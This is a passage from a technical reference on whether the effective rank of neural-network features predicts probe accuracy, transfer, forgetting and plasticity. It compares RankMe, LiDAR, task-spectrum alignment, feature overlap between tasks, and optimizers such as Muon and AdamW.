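**Where RankMe fails.** Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR*, point out that high rank is easy to produce without learning anything useful. A random network can have it, and multiplying the features by a suitable matrix can give them almost any spectrum. Their alternative treats each image as its own class and its altered versions as members of that class. With $\Sigma_b$ as the covariance of the class means and $\Sigma_w$ as the average covariance within classes, LiDAR is the entropy rank of the eigenvalues of

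$$\Sigma_w^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_b\,\Sigma_w^{-1/2}.$$

A direction counts only if different images vary along it more than altered versions of the same image do. Multiplying the features by an invertible matrix also barely changes the measure, because the matrix affects $\Sigma_b$ and $\Sigma_w$ in the same way.

The table compares the two measures with linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet. Kendall's $\tau$ measures how often two rankings order a pair of models the same way. It is 1 if they agree on every pair and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs.

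| Training method | $\tau$: RankMe | $\tau$: LiDAR | RankMe's pick | LiDAR's pick | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.82 | 56.5% | 58.9% | 59.1% |
| I-JEPA, grid search | 0.58 | 0.82 | 56.8% | 67.9% | 70.6% |
| I-JEPA, random search | 0.83 | 0.84 | 53.4% | 61.2% | 69.0% |
| data2vec | 0.22 | 0.55 | 48.7% | 59.4% | 60.4% |

I-JEPA and data2vec hide parts of the input and predict their features from the rest. In the random search, RankMe ordered 20 I-JEPA models well overall, but the model it ranked highest was more than 15 points below the best, so a good overall correlation doesn't guarantee that the top-ranked model is a good choice.

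RankMe also became less reliable as training continued. For VICReg, a method that explicitly pushes features apart, RankMe's rank correlation with accuracy fell from 0.61 at epoch 20 to 0.32 at epoch 100. In I-JEPA runs, effective rank rose early and then dropped, and accuracy peaked far from the point of highest effective rank.

The choice of inputs caused part of the problem. When Thilak and colleagues computed RankMe on altered images like those used in training, $\tau$ for the I-JEPA grid rose from 0.58 to 0.75, and RankMe picked the same run as LiDAR. LiDAR also fails in some cases, including negative correlations with accuracy for VICReg when the features have many dimensions. RankMe is still used despite these results. For example, *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses it to profile models for microscope images of tissue.

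### Alignment between the target and the spectrum

Neither reading accounts for which directions carry the information for the task. Two networks can produce features with the same eigenvalues but different eigenvectors. For example, one might encode bird species along its strongest direction while the other encodes the background there. Their effective ranks are equal, but a probe that classifies species can still do much better on one network's features.

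The theory of kernel regression predicts how much better. A linear probe is a simple case of it. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020) derives the average error for a given spectrum and target. Suppose that the features have eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and that a share $c_i$ of the target's variance lies along eigenvector $i$. The probe sees $n$ labelled examples, fewer than the number of directions, and fits them exactly with the smallest possible weights. One first solves for a cutoff $\kappa$:

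$$\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}=n .$$

The probe largely learns the parts of the target along directions with variance well above $\kappa$ and misses those along directions well below it. The expected share of the target's variance that it misses on new inputs is

$$E=\frac{1}{1-g}\sum_i c_i\Big(\frac{\kappa}{\lambda_i+\kappa}\Big)^2,\qquad g=\frac1n\sum_i\Big(\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}\Big)^2 .$$

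The formula is exact only in the limit of many examples and directions, and real features don't fully meet its assumptions, but it is accurate enough for an illustration.

Take features with ten strong directions of variance 1 and 90 weak ones of variance 0.01, and a probe with 50 labelled examples. Then $\kappa$ is about 0.012 and $g$ about 0.55. For comparison, the last row has 100 directions of equal variance:

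| Features | Target lies along | Entropy rank | Variance the probe misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 strong and 90 weak directions | A strong direction | 15.9 | 0.03% |
| 10 strong and 90 weak directions | A weak direction | 15.9 | 69% |
| 100 equal directions | Any direction | 100 | 50% |

The low-rank features are far better than the flat ones if the target lies along their strong directions, and worse if it doesn't. When nobody knows the task in advance, a high rank guards against very poor results but gives mediocre ones on every task. Self-supervised learning is close to this situation, because its features must serve tasks that weren't specified during training.

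The advantage depends on having few labels. With 1,000 noise-free examples, an unregularised probe would recover the target exactly in all three cases, because the spectrum no longer matters once every direction has enough data. In practice, regularisation and incomplete training preserve some of the advantage. Comparisons of optimizers should still report probe results with both few and many labels.

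**Noisy labels.** A long tail of weak directions can also help when the labels contain errors. A probe that fits 50 noisy labels exactly also fits the noise. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, this adds $\sigma^2 g/(1-g)$ to the error, or about $1.24\,\sigma^2$ for the features with 90 weak directions. Replacing those 90 directions with 10,000 of variance 0.0001 keeps the tail's total variance about the same but reduces the added error to about $0.24\,\sigma^2$, because the fitted noise is spread over so many directions that it barely affects predictions on new inputs.

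Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler proved a general version of this in 2020 under the name benign overfitting. Up to constant factors, the cost of fitting the noise is

$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac{k}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{\text{tail}}}\Big),$$

where $k$ is the number of strong directions and $R_{\text{tail}}$ is the participation ratio of the remaining eigenvalues, which must be much larger than $n$. In the example, $R_{\text{tail}}$ rises from 90 to 10,000, while the participation ratio of the whole spectrum moves only from 11.9 to 12.1. A single effective rank would miss the change almost entirely.

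**Measuring alignment.** With some labels, alignment is as easy to compute as effective rank. For a target $y$ with mean $\bar y$ and unit eigenvectors $v_i$, let

$$a_i=\frac{\mathbb E\big[(y-\bar y)\,v_i^\top(z-\bar z)\big]}{\sqrt{\lambda_i}},\qquad A(k)=\frac{\sum_{i\le k}a_i^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}.$$

$A(k)$ is the share of the linearly predictable target variance that lies in the top $k$ directions. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* calls this curve the cumulative power distribution and proves that, when two targets share the same features, the one with the higher curve has lower relative error at every sample size. Estimates of $a_i$ are noisy when the eigenvalues are small, so estimating $A(k)$ requires either many more labels than directions or keeping only the leading directions.

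Supervised training tends to align a representation's strongest directions with the training task. In *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Yadav (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Keeping only the nine strongest of its 512 feature directions lowered accuracy by just 0.05 points, while keeping eight lowered it by 3.0 and keeping seven by 5.2. This drop below nine is expected if the class differences fill the strongest directions, because ten centred class means can span at most nine directions.

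A flat spectrum need not suit the task. *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models* (Kang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that predict the results of actions and choose the action whose predicted features are closest to those of a goal. Training pushes the features towards equal variance in every direction, which would give the highest possible effective rank. In a linear model, the distance between features then weights an error in each quantity by the inverse of that quantity's variance in the training data. If the variance of an agent's position is nine times as large along one axis as along the other, an equal error along the axis with less variance counts nine times as much, whether or not it matters more to the task. Letting the variances differ, within a limit, improved planning in all four test environments, but raising the limit further did not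 always help.

### Correlations across many models

If alignment matters so much, a correlation between effective rank and accuracy across many models needs careful reading. Yadav computed the participation ratio of final-layer features in 52 pretrained ImageNet classifiers from 13 architecture families. Models with a higher ratio tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.64 when the features were computed on CIFAR-10 images and 0.50 on ImageNet images. After removing the linear effect of log parameter count from both the ratio and accuracy, the partial correlations were 0.75 and 0.67.

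The partial correlation controls only for model size. The 52 models also differ in the width of the final layer, which caps the participation ratio, and in depth, data augmentation, training length and year of design. A more recent training recipe could raise both accuracy and rank even if rank has no effect on accuracy. Models from the same family also resemble each other, so the 52 models provide fewer than 52 independent observations. Correlations within each family, or across runs that differ in one setting, would be better evidence of whether rank affects accuracy.

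The sign of the relationship changes with the task:

| Models | Task | Correlation of participation ratio with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 52 pretrained image classifiers | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | +0.50 |
| 8 fine-tuned language models | SST-2, 2 classes | −0.96 |
| 4 fine-tuned language models | MNLI, 3 classes | −0.94 |

The number of classes is a plausible explanation. A fully collapsed classifier has $K-1$ directions for $K$ classes, so the participation ratio of accurate models should approach 1 on SST-2 and 2 on MNLI. The most accurate models had ratios of 1.27 and 1.89, and the least accurate had 4.43 and 5.21. Tasks with many classes leave room for the ratio to grow as a model improves. The correlations are fragile, though, because they come from only eight and four models.

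Yadav also argues that the link is causal, because adding noise to the features raised the participation ratio and lowered accuracy, with a correlation of −0.94 between the two changes. But noise raises any effective rank and, independently, blurs the differences between classes. In ResNet-18, accuracy fell by only 1.5 points even though the ratio rose from 10 to 229. Higher rank also went with lower accuracy in this experiment, the opposite of the pattern across the 52 classifiers.

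In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) avoided many of these problems by training 108 small language models themselves, varying only the size, the amount of data and a few training settings. The models had 4 to 75 million parameters, not counting the embeddings. They mainly measured the entropy rank of the unembedding matrix, the weights that turn final features into word scores, again using unsquared singular values.

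Models with a higher rank usually had a lower loss, but there were many exceptions. Among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, the rank ranged from about 40% to 80% of its maximum. The training settings explain much of the pattern:

- Larger batches raised the rank consistently, while the loss first fell and then rose again.
- Stronger weight decay raised the rank in every size of model, but the smallest models performed best with weak decay.
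- More training data both raised the rank and lowered the loss, which by itself would create a correlation between them.

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that a high rank is a by-product of settings that often work well. They also examined Pythia-14M, a small public language model that gets worse late in training as its rank drops sharply, a decline that others had blamed on low rank. They trained a comparable model with the same configuration but a different arrangement of attention layers, and it showed neither the decline in performance nor the sharp drop in rank. A version trained with small batches on less data lost much of its rank but performed no worse.

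These results concern weights. The ranks of the final-layer features varied much less between models and did not reliably predict performance either. So if two runs in an optimizer comparison differ in batch size or weight decay, that could produce a gap in rank with no consistent effect on quality.

Rank can also rise as a model gets worse. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* continued training copies of a language model from a shared checkpoint under different conditions. With duplicated training data, RankMe rose by 96 to 109, against about 2 in healthy runs. With too high a learning rate, RankMe fell in all three seeds, but a version that subtracts the mean rose in two of them. A fixed rule such as "falling rank means trouble" would have missed the first fault, and its result for the second would have depended on whether the mean was subtracted.

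### Transfer and distribution shift

Increasing accuracy on the training distribution can make transfer worse, because a classifier can discard distinctions that its own classes don't need. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained five types of image classifier on datasets such as CIFAR-10, using SGD and AdamW with many learning rates and weight decays. They then tested the features on classes that the networks had never seen, such as those of CIFAR-100. Networks with nearly identical accuracy on the original classes transferred very differently.

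The best warning signs came from the shape of the cloud of points that each class forms in feature space. Chou and colleagues describe these clouds by an effective dimension $D$, a radius $\rho$ and a utility $\Psi$ between 0 and 1. For $P$ classes, the number of randomly chosen dimensions in which the classes typically remain separable is

$$N_{\text{crit}}=\frac{P\,D}{\Psi\,(1+\rho^{-2})}.$$

A lower $N_{\text{crit}}$ means easier separation, so halving $D$ makes the original classes easier to tell apart if $\rho$ and $\Psi$ stay the same. Yet a lower $D$ predicted worse transfer, so in the same network a low dimension can be a good sign for separating the original classes and a bad sign for transfer. Lower utility also predicted worse transfer, but unlike a lower $D$, it makes the original classes harder to separate.

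The pattern held for public ImageNet models. The comparison covered 20 architectures, each with two published sets of weights, and the newer set had the higher ImageNet accuracy. When the older weights had a higher $D$ and $\Psi$, they tended to transfer better despite their lower accuracy.

$D$ measures variation within each class, giving more weight to the points that matter most for separating classes, so it differs from the effective rank of the whole layer. Simpler statistics, including covariance measures, predicted transfer less well than $D$. A layer could have a high overall rank because its class means are far apart in many directions, and still have lost the variation within classes that a new task needs. Muon's better transfer in the experiments of Ruan and colleagues is consistent with the idea that more varied features help, but confirming it would require measuring variation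 within each class.

Under distribution shift, performance depends on which of several useful features the network relies on. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) notes that researchers usually credit a bias towards simple solutions for good generalisation, but that an extreme form of it can worsen performance on shifted data. This can happen because a simple feature may predict the label only in the training set.

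Dragutinović and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. Every training image had one bright pixel whose position identified the digit. At test time they removed the pixel or moved it to the position for another digit. SGD relied on the digit's shape for longer than Muon did and reached a higher peak accuracy on images without the pixel. As they made the pixel brighter, Muon did better. SGD then learned the pixel first because the pixel had become the stronger feature, whereas Muon learned the pixel and the shape together.

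They did not measure effective rank in this experiment, and it might not have revealed the problem. Linear probes on the last hidden layer could read both the digit and the pixel throughout training, under either optimizer. The networks differed in how strongly they relied on each feature, so effective rank could have been the same for a network that recognises digits and one that relies mostly on the pixel.

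For language models, loss on the training distribution predicted loss on shifted data better than rank did. Across the 108 models that Kulkarni and colleagues studied, loss on programming-language text had an almost linear relation to loss on ordinary training text, but no consistent relation to the rank of the unembedding matrix.

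## Judging interference and forgetting

A network that learns one task after another often loses accuracy on the earlier ones. McCloskey and Cohen described this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. It comes from interference, in which the weight changes that reduce the error on a new task also change the outputs on an old one.

Pascanu and colleagues expect features of low effective rank to suffer less interference, because a task that uses fewer directions leaves more of them free for later tasks. In their shuffled-digit experiment, the networks trained with Shampoo had both the lowest rank and the best retention. But free directions help only if later tasks use them. The effective rank of one task's features doesn't show whether they will, though a different quantity that is just as easy to compute does.

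### Overlap between two tasks' features

Take a linear readout, which predicts $w\cdot z$ from features $z$ that stay fixed. After learning task A, it trains on one input from task B with features $z_B$. If its error there is $e$, a gradient step on the squared loss changes $w$ by $-\eta e z_B$. The prediction for an old input with features $z_A$ therefore changes by

$$-\eta\, e\,(z_A\cdot z_B).$$

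The old output moves in proportion to the inner product of the two feature vectors. To average over inputs, let $\Sigma_A=\mathbb E[z_Az_A^\top]$ be the second-moment matrix of task A's features, which is the covariance without subtracting the mean, and define $\Sigma_B$ in the same way. The mean of $(z_A\cdot z_B)^2$ is $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_A\Sigma_B)$. Dividing each matrix by its trace removes the overall scale and gives

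$$I=\operatorname{tr}(S_AS_B),\qquad S_A=\frac{\Sigma_A}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_A},\quad S_B=\frac{\Sigma_B}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_B}.$$

If all feature vectors have the same length, $I$ is the average squared cosine between an old input's features and a new one's.

If the two tasks have the same second-moment matrix, $I$ is the sum of the squared eigenvalue shares, which is one over the participation ratio. In that case, a lower effective rank means more interference.

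Suppose a layer has $d=100$ units, and each task's features have mean zero and vary equally along $r$ directions. Then $I$ equals the share of directions that the two subspaces have in common, divided by $r$:

| Rank $r$ of each task | Identical subspaces | Randomly placed subspaces, on average | Lowest possible average over pairs of ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
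| 50 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Interference between randomly placed subspaces averages $1/d$ at every rank, because a low rank makes each collision less likely but more damaging, and the two effects cancel exactly. Interference varies more at low rank. When $d=100$, the mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation is about 0.003 at $r=5$ and about 0.0001 at $r=50$.

Tasks don't interfere if their subspaces are perpendicular, but ten tasks can all have perpendicular subspaces only if $r$ is at most 10. At $r=50$ they must share directions, and even the best arrangement interferes only slightly less than a random one. Low rank therefore allows tasks to avoid interference but doesn't guarantee it. If the tasks share the same few directions, low rank makes the interference worse.

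The mean has to stay in the features here because the readout multiplies the whole feature vector, although the rest of this reference recommends subtracting it before computing an effective rank. Suppose the features of two tasks vary along perpendicular directions but have the same mean, and the squared length of the mean equals each task's total variance. The mean then makes up half of each trace, and $I=0.25$. This interference is higher than any in the table, and the centred spectra would not show it.

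The cosine similarities in Pascanu and colleagues' class-pair experiment are more relevant to interference than their plot of the covariance spectrum. If the cosines come from uncentred features, the overlap correctly predicts that Adam, which has the higher cosines, forgets more than Shampoo.

Computing $I$ requires one second-moment matrix per task, taken from the network before it is trained on task B. The estimate avoids the small-sample bias of the participation ratio because it never pairs an input with itself.

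### From overlap to forgetting

Overlap measures how far an error on task B would move the outputs on task A. The amount of forgetting also depends on how much the readout has to change. Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, gives the exact relation for fixed features, a squared loss and a readout that has fitted task A perfectly. If learning task B changes the readout by $\Delta$, the loss on task A rises by

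$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top\Sigma_A\Delta .$$

Moving the weights raises task A's loss only along directions that task A uses. Suppose both tasks use a single direction of variance 1, where the optimal weight is 1 for task A and −1 for task B. Learning B moves the weight by 2 and raises A's loss by 2. No single readout is optimal for both tasks, and the best compromise, a weight of 0, leaves each task's loss ½ above its minimum. If B's optimal weight had also been 1, the weight would not have moved, and the tasks could have shared the direction without any increase in loss.

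This may explain why forgetting isn't always worst for the most similar tasks. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that image classifiers forgot most when consecutive tasks were moderately similar. Very different tasks would share few directions, while very similar tasks would use their shared directions in the same way. *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks* (2022) found a consistent result for very different tasks in linear regression with more parameters than data, where nearly perpendicular tasks were less prone to forgetting.

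**Deep networks.** When the earlier layers also learn, a step on a new input changes the output on an old one through every layer. For a network with one output, the change through one layer's weights is proportional to

$$(x_A\cdot x_B)\,(\delta_A\cdot\delta_B),$$

where $x$ is the layer's incoming representation and $\delta$ is the derivative of the output with respect to the layer's outputs. The rank of the incoming features bears only on the left-hand factor. In the shuffled-digit network, the features entering the first layer are the pixels themselves, so no optimizer can change their overlap. A lower rank in the hidden layer could reduce interference in the output weights, but its effect on the first layer's weights is indirect, through $\delta$.

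The fixed-feature formula also becomes less accurate with depth. Störk found that the correlation between predicted and actual forgetting was above 0.9999 in a network with one hidden layer, but about 0.4 in deeper networks whose features changed during training. *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (2020) approximates deep networks as linear in their weights. Pascanu and colleagues support their argument by citing its result that less overlap between tasks gives less forgetting, but a low rank doesn't guarantee low overlap.

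**Measured rank and forgetting.** In *Why Do Neural Networks Forget*, Zhu and Jin (2026) trained a small network on five pairs of handwritten digits in sequence and found the opposite of what Pascanu and colleagues would expect. With plain SGD, the entropy rank of the last hidden layer fell from about 45 after the second pair to about 12 after the fourth, while forgetting rose sharply. With replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into each batch, the rank kept rising and the network forgot almost nothing. Zhu and Jin conclude that collapsing features drive forgetting.

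A high rank may also be a result of remembering rather than its cause, because a network that still distinguishes ten digits needs more directions than one that distinguishes only the latest two. The paper's data also include a counterexample, a recurrent convolutional network that had a low rank under every training method yet forgot less than the plain network.

*Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) tracked individual features and found that overlap made them vulnerable mainly while they were weak and newly learned. Once features were strong, they survived even in a shared subspace. When a new task arrived, its embeddings had about the same effective rank as those of tasks the model had already learned, so per-task rank could not have distinguished learned tasks from unlearned ones or predicted which tasks the model would forget.

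### Methods that protect earlier tasks

Several methods create the separation that low rank only permits. Orthogonal Gradient Descent, Gradient Projection Memory and Orthogonal Weight Modification all remove from each update the part that would disturb earlier tasks. If the columns of $U$ are the top $k$ directions of the old features, a projection of this kind replaces a layer's update $\Delta W$ with

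$$\Delta W\,(I-UU^\top),$$

where $I$ is now the identity matrix. An old input that lies entirely within the protected directions then produces the same output as before.

Low rank has a definite value for limiting interference and forgetting, because each protected direction is one that later tasks can't use. The number of directions to protect is the threshold rank computed on second moments. For a linear readout, protecting $k$ directions limits forgetting to at most $\tfrac12\lambda_{k+1}\|\Delta\|^2$, where $\lambda_{k+1}$ is the largest unprotected eigenvalue and $\Delta$ is the change in the readout's weights. The participation ratio can badly understate the number of directions needed. With one eigenvalue of 10 and twenty of 1, it is 7.5, but protecting the top eight directions would leave 43% of the energy unprotected.

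Protecting the old task also reduces accuracy on the new one when the two conflict. In one of Störk's simulations, ordinary training raised the old task's loss by 13.94. Projection kept that loss at essentially zero but left an error of exactly 13.94 on the new task. In another simulation, each task used two directions of a 24-dimensional space, and projection worked without loss until twelve tasks had filled the space. Störk's method projects only when tasks conflict and lets similar tasks share directions. With limited data, sharing did better once the similarity between the tasks' targets exceeded about 0.26.

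Language-model researchers often use LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and learns a correction to each matrix as the product of two narrow matrices, whose width caps the correction's rank. O-LoRA penalises overlap between a new correction and the subspaces of earlier tasks, while ELLA penalises overlap with the accumulated earlier corrections.

The cap on the rank may matter less than the direction of the correction. In synthetic tests, *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found nearly the same forgetting at every LoRA rank from 1 to 32 (0.806 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.007). Forgetting instead increased with the angle between the tasks' subspaces, the opposite of what we would expect if feature overlap caused forgetting. The study measured angles between accumulated gradients, which depend on the tasks' errors as well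 as their features, so a wide angle may partly indicate that the tasks disagree.

### Updates that spread over many directions

Low rank in the features is supposed to reduce forgetting, yet two studies credit Muon, which makes high-rank updates, with the same benefit. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Meets Task Interference*, start from the change that a weight update causes in an old output. To first order, one layer contributes $\langle\Delta W,J\rangle$, the sum of the products of matching entries in the update $\Delta W$ and in $J$, the derivative of the output with respect to the layer's weights. They prove that

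$$|\langle\Delta W,J\rangle|\le\|\Delta W\|_2\,\|J\|_*,$$

where $\|\Delta W\|_2$ is the update's largest singular value (its spectral norm) and $\|J\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $J$. An update can't move an output by more than its strongest direction allows. The old model and its data largely determine $\|J\|_*$, but the optimizer influences $\|\Delta W\|_2$.

For a fixed Frobenius norm, an update spread over more directions has a smaller spectral norm (largest singular value). Liu, Yin and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP image models and found that the stable rank of the total weight change averaged 15.1 with AdamW and 171.5 with Muon. If both changes had the same Frobenius norm, Muon's spectral norm would be about 3.4 times smaller.

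They also split the interference between the singular directions of the update. In ViT-B/32, the strongest 10% of directions carried 63.5% of the interference under AdamW and 29.0% under Muon. These are shares, so they don't show that the total fell, but a separate measurement does. It is the ratio of a weight change's effect on another task, here street-number images, to its effect on its own task. The ratio was lower under Muon for every task they fine-tuned on. For satellite images, it was 1.01 under AdamW and 0.67 under Muon.

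The gains in accuracy were consistent. "Merging" here means fine-tuning eight copies of a model on eight tasks and adding up their weight changes:

| Experiment | AdamW | Muon | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging eight tasks, ViT-B/32 | 70.32% | 75.34% | +5.02 |
| Merging eight tasks, ViT-B/16 | 75.39% | 78.81% | +3.42 |
| Merging eight tasks, ViT-L/14 | 84.07% | 87.89% | +3.82 |
| LoRA, CIFAR-100 as 5 tasks in sequence | 93.92% | 95.61% | +1.69 |
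| LoRA, CIFAR-100 as 20 tasks in sequence | 91.81% | 96.07% | +4.26 |
| Specialised adapters, 11 datasets in sequence | 76.9% | 78.3% | +1.4 |

The merging result on ViT-B/32 is the cleanest evidence. Before merging, the fine-tuned copies differed by only 0.23 points on average between optimizers, so nearly all of the gain arose when the weight changes were combined. But the merging runs used a single seed and one fixed learning rate per optimizer, and the bound depends on the size of the update as well as its shape. In the sequential experiments, the accuracies reflect both how well the model learned each task and how well it remembered it.

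**Separating learning from forgetting.** Sincari, Gheorghe and Barbalau (2026), in *Muon Can Outperform Dedicated Continual Learning Methods*, separate the two. They trained the language model T5-Large on four text-classification tasks, using three task orders and five seeds. Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks between the moment the model learns them and the end of the sequence. Zero means no net forgetting:

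| Method | Optimizer | Accuracy just after learning | Backward transfer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | AdamW | 83.1 | −9.70 | 75.8 |
| Plain LoRA | Muon | 83.3 | −2.73 | 81.2 |
| O-LoRA | AdamW | 82.3 | −1.69 | 81.0 |
| O-LoRA | Muon | 82.4 | −2.85 | 80.3 |
| ELLA | AdamW | 80.7 | −1.44 | 79.6 |
| ELLA | Muon | 72.7 | −1.93 | 71.2 |

With plain LoRA, Muon learned each task about as well as AdamW and forgot much less. Step size doesn't explain the difference in forgetting, since the median Muon step was 0.91 times as large as AdamW's. Measured by stable rank, however, a single AdamW step used between 1.4 and 1.8 effective directions across the three methods, while a Muon step used about 7, close to the maximum of 8 that the LoRA width allowed.

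But the table also contains a case against high-rank updates as the explanation. O-LoRA with AdamW forgot less than plain LoRA with Muon, although its steps used only 1.4 effective directions. A concentrated update does little harm if it points away from what earlier tasks use. (The O-LoRA steps were also about a quarter smaller than those of plain LoRA.)

On TRACE, a harder benchmark of eight tasks that include code, several languages and reasoning, Muon raised the final accuracy of plain LoRA by 5.4 points. The gain came from learning each task better rather than from better retention. Backward transfer was within one point of zero for every method under both optimizers, so there was little forgetting to remove.

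### Why low-rank features and high-rank updates can both help

The two claims concern different matrices in the same formula. For an update $\Delta W$ to one layer, the average squared change in that layer's outputs on task A is

$$\mathbb E\,\|\Delta W x\|^2=\operatorname{tr}\big(\Delta W\,\Sigma_A\,\Delta W^\top\big),$$

where $\Sigma_A$ is now the second-moment matrix of the features entering the layer. A lower feature rank changes $\Sigma_A$ and leaves more directions in which $\Delta W$ is harmless. A flatter update changes $\Delta W$ and puts less of it into any one direction, which helps if the tasks share their strongest directions.

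For example, suppose the features of tasks A and B each have total energy 1. Half of each task's energy lies in one direction that both tasks share, and the rest is split equally among nine weak directions of the task's own, with 1/18 in each. Consider an update for task B with a total squared size of 1, distributed in proportion to the energy of B's features. It puts half of its squared size into the shared direction, so its stable rank is 2 and the mean squared change in A's outputs is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=0.25$. With the same features, an orthogonalized update of the same size puts a tenth into each of B's ten directions, so its stable rank is 10 and the change is only $\tfrac1{10}\cdot\tfrac12=0.05$.

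The orthogonalized update can also interfere more than the one that follows the new task's energy. Suppose task A's energy is spread evenly over nine directions, and task B has half of its energy in a direction that A doesn't use and 1/18 in each of A's nine. The update that follows B's energy is concentrated in the direction A doesn't use, and it changes A's outputs by 0.056. The orthogonalized update strengthens B's weak directions, which are the ones A uses, and changes A's outputs by 0.1.

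Muon causes more forgetting than Adam in some settings. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2-7B, a language model pretrained with Adam, on mathematics problems. Its average score on five commonsense tests fell from 63.5% to 56.8% with Adam and to 55.4% with Muon. The model fine-tuned with Muon also scored lower on mathematics (57.4% against 61.7%), so the extra forgetting didn't come with better learning. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) also found more forgetting with Muon-based methods in two small language models pretrained with AdamW. After fine-tuning, the loss on held-out pretraining text was 3.30 with AdamW and 3.37 to 3.42 with Muon-based methods in one model, and 3.81 with AdamW and 4.10 to 4.11 with Muon-based methods in the other.

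Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, trace differences in forgetting to the optimizer used for pretraining. They pretrained GPT-2 models with AdamW and with Muon, then fine-tuned each with both optimizers over a range of learning rates so they could compare forgetting at equal performance on the new task. Models pretrained with either optimizer forgot less when fine-tuned with that same optimizer.

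They explain this with the same measure of interference, $\tfrac12\mathbb E\|\Delta Wx\|^2$, and the finding that AdamW produces sparser activations. Suppose an update to one output unit has 100 entries of size 0.1, roughly as Adam would make them. If an old activation vector of length 1 is concentrated on a single unit, the update changes the output by 0.1. If the vector is spread evenly over all 100 units, the output can change by as much as 1. Adam's updates therefore have little effect on the outputs of sparse features. Rotating the features would remove this protection without changing their effective rank, so the protection depends on localization (few active units per input).

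A mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers may also explain why these results differ from those of the Muon studies. The Muon studies had this mismatch too, since T5 and CLIP were pretrained with Adam or a variant of it. But they measured the forgetting of earlier fine-tuning tasks, which the models had learned with the same optimizer, whereas Qu and colleagues measured the loss of pretrained knowledge.

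### An experiment that would separate them

No study here varies the rank of the features and the shape of the updates independently. Sincari and colleagues propose half of the experiment needed to do this, with one optimizer that flattens the spectrum of each update but leaves its size free, and another that constrains the size but leaves the spectrum free. They also plan to measure the angles between successive tasks' updates, since an update with a flat spectrum can still reuse directions from the previous task's update.

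A full test would cross the two factors:

1. Train several copies of a network to the same loss on task A, using a penalty on the spectrum to give some copies a low participation ratio and others a high one.
2. Record $\operatorname{tr}(S_AS_B)$ for each copy before it trains on task B.
3. Train every copy on task B with updates of the form $U\Sigma^{p}V^\top$, where $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the momentum matrix. Vary $p$ from 1 (ordinary momentum) to 0 (Muon), and rescale every update to the same Frobenius norm.
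4. Stop all runs at the same loss on task B and measure how much the loss on task A has risen.

If flat updates protect old tasks, forgetting should fall as $p$ approaches 0, for both low-rank and high-rank features. If low-rank features protect them, the low-rank copies should forget less at every $p$. If forgetting follows the recorded overlap more closely than it follows $p$ or rank, where the tasks' features lie is what matters, and researchers should report the overlap instead of the rank. The shuffled-digit network would also suit this test, though its first layer would need separate measurements.

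## Judging whether a network is losing its ability to learn

After long training, a network can become worse at learning new tasks even if it has forgotten none of the old ones. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. The most direct test is to train the old network and a freshly initialised one on the same new task for the same number of steps. If the fresh network does better, the old one has lost plasticity.

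Repeating that test throughout training takes a lot of compute, so many researchers monitor the effective rank of the features instead. If two inputs have identical features, no change to the output weights can give them different predictions. The earlier layers must first learn to tell the inputs apart, which usually takes longer. More generally, if the features have rank $r$, adjusting the output weights alone can fit targets in only $r$ independent directions, so a falling rank leaves fewer new targets that the network can learn quickly. The argument is weaker for the network as a whole, because the earlier layers may restore the missing directions when a new task requires them.

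### Rank collapse in reinforcement learning

The worry about falling rank grew out of value-based reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to predict the future reward $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Its training target is usually

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The target contains the network's own earlier prediction, a method called bootstrapping. The targets therefore change as the network learns, and it has to keep fitting new ones.

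*Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) tracked the threshold rank of the last hidden layer, which is the smallest number of singular values that add up to 99% of the sum of them all. After an initial learning period, the rank dropped in Atari games, simulated robot control and a small grid environment. In Atari networks trained on recorded play, only 20 to 100 of 512 dimensions remained active. Scores generally fell with the rank, and taking more gradient steps for each step of play lowered both.

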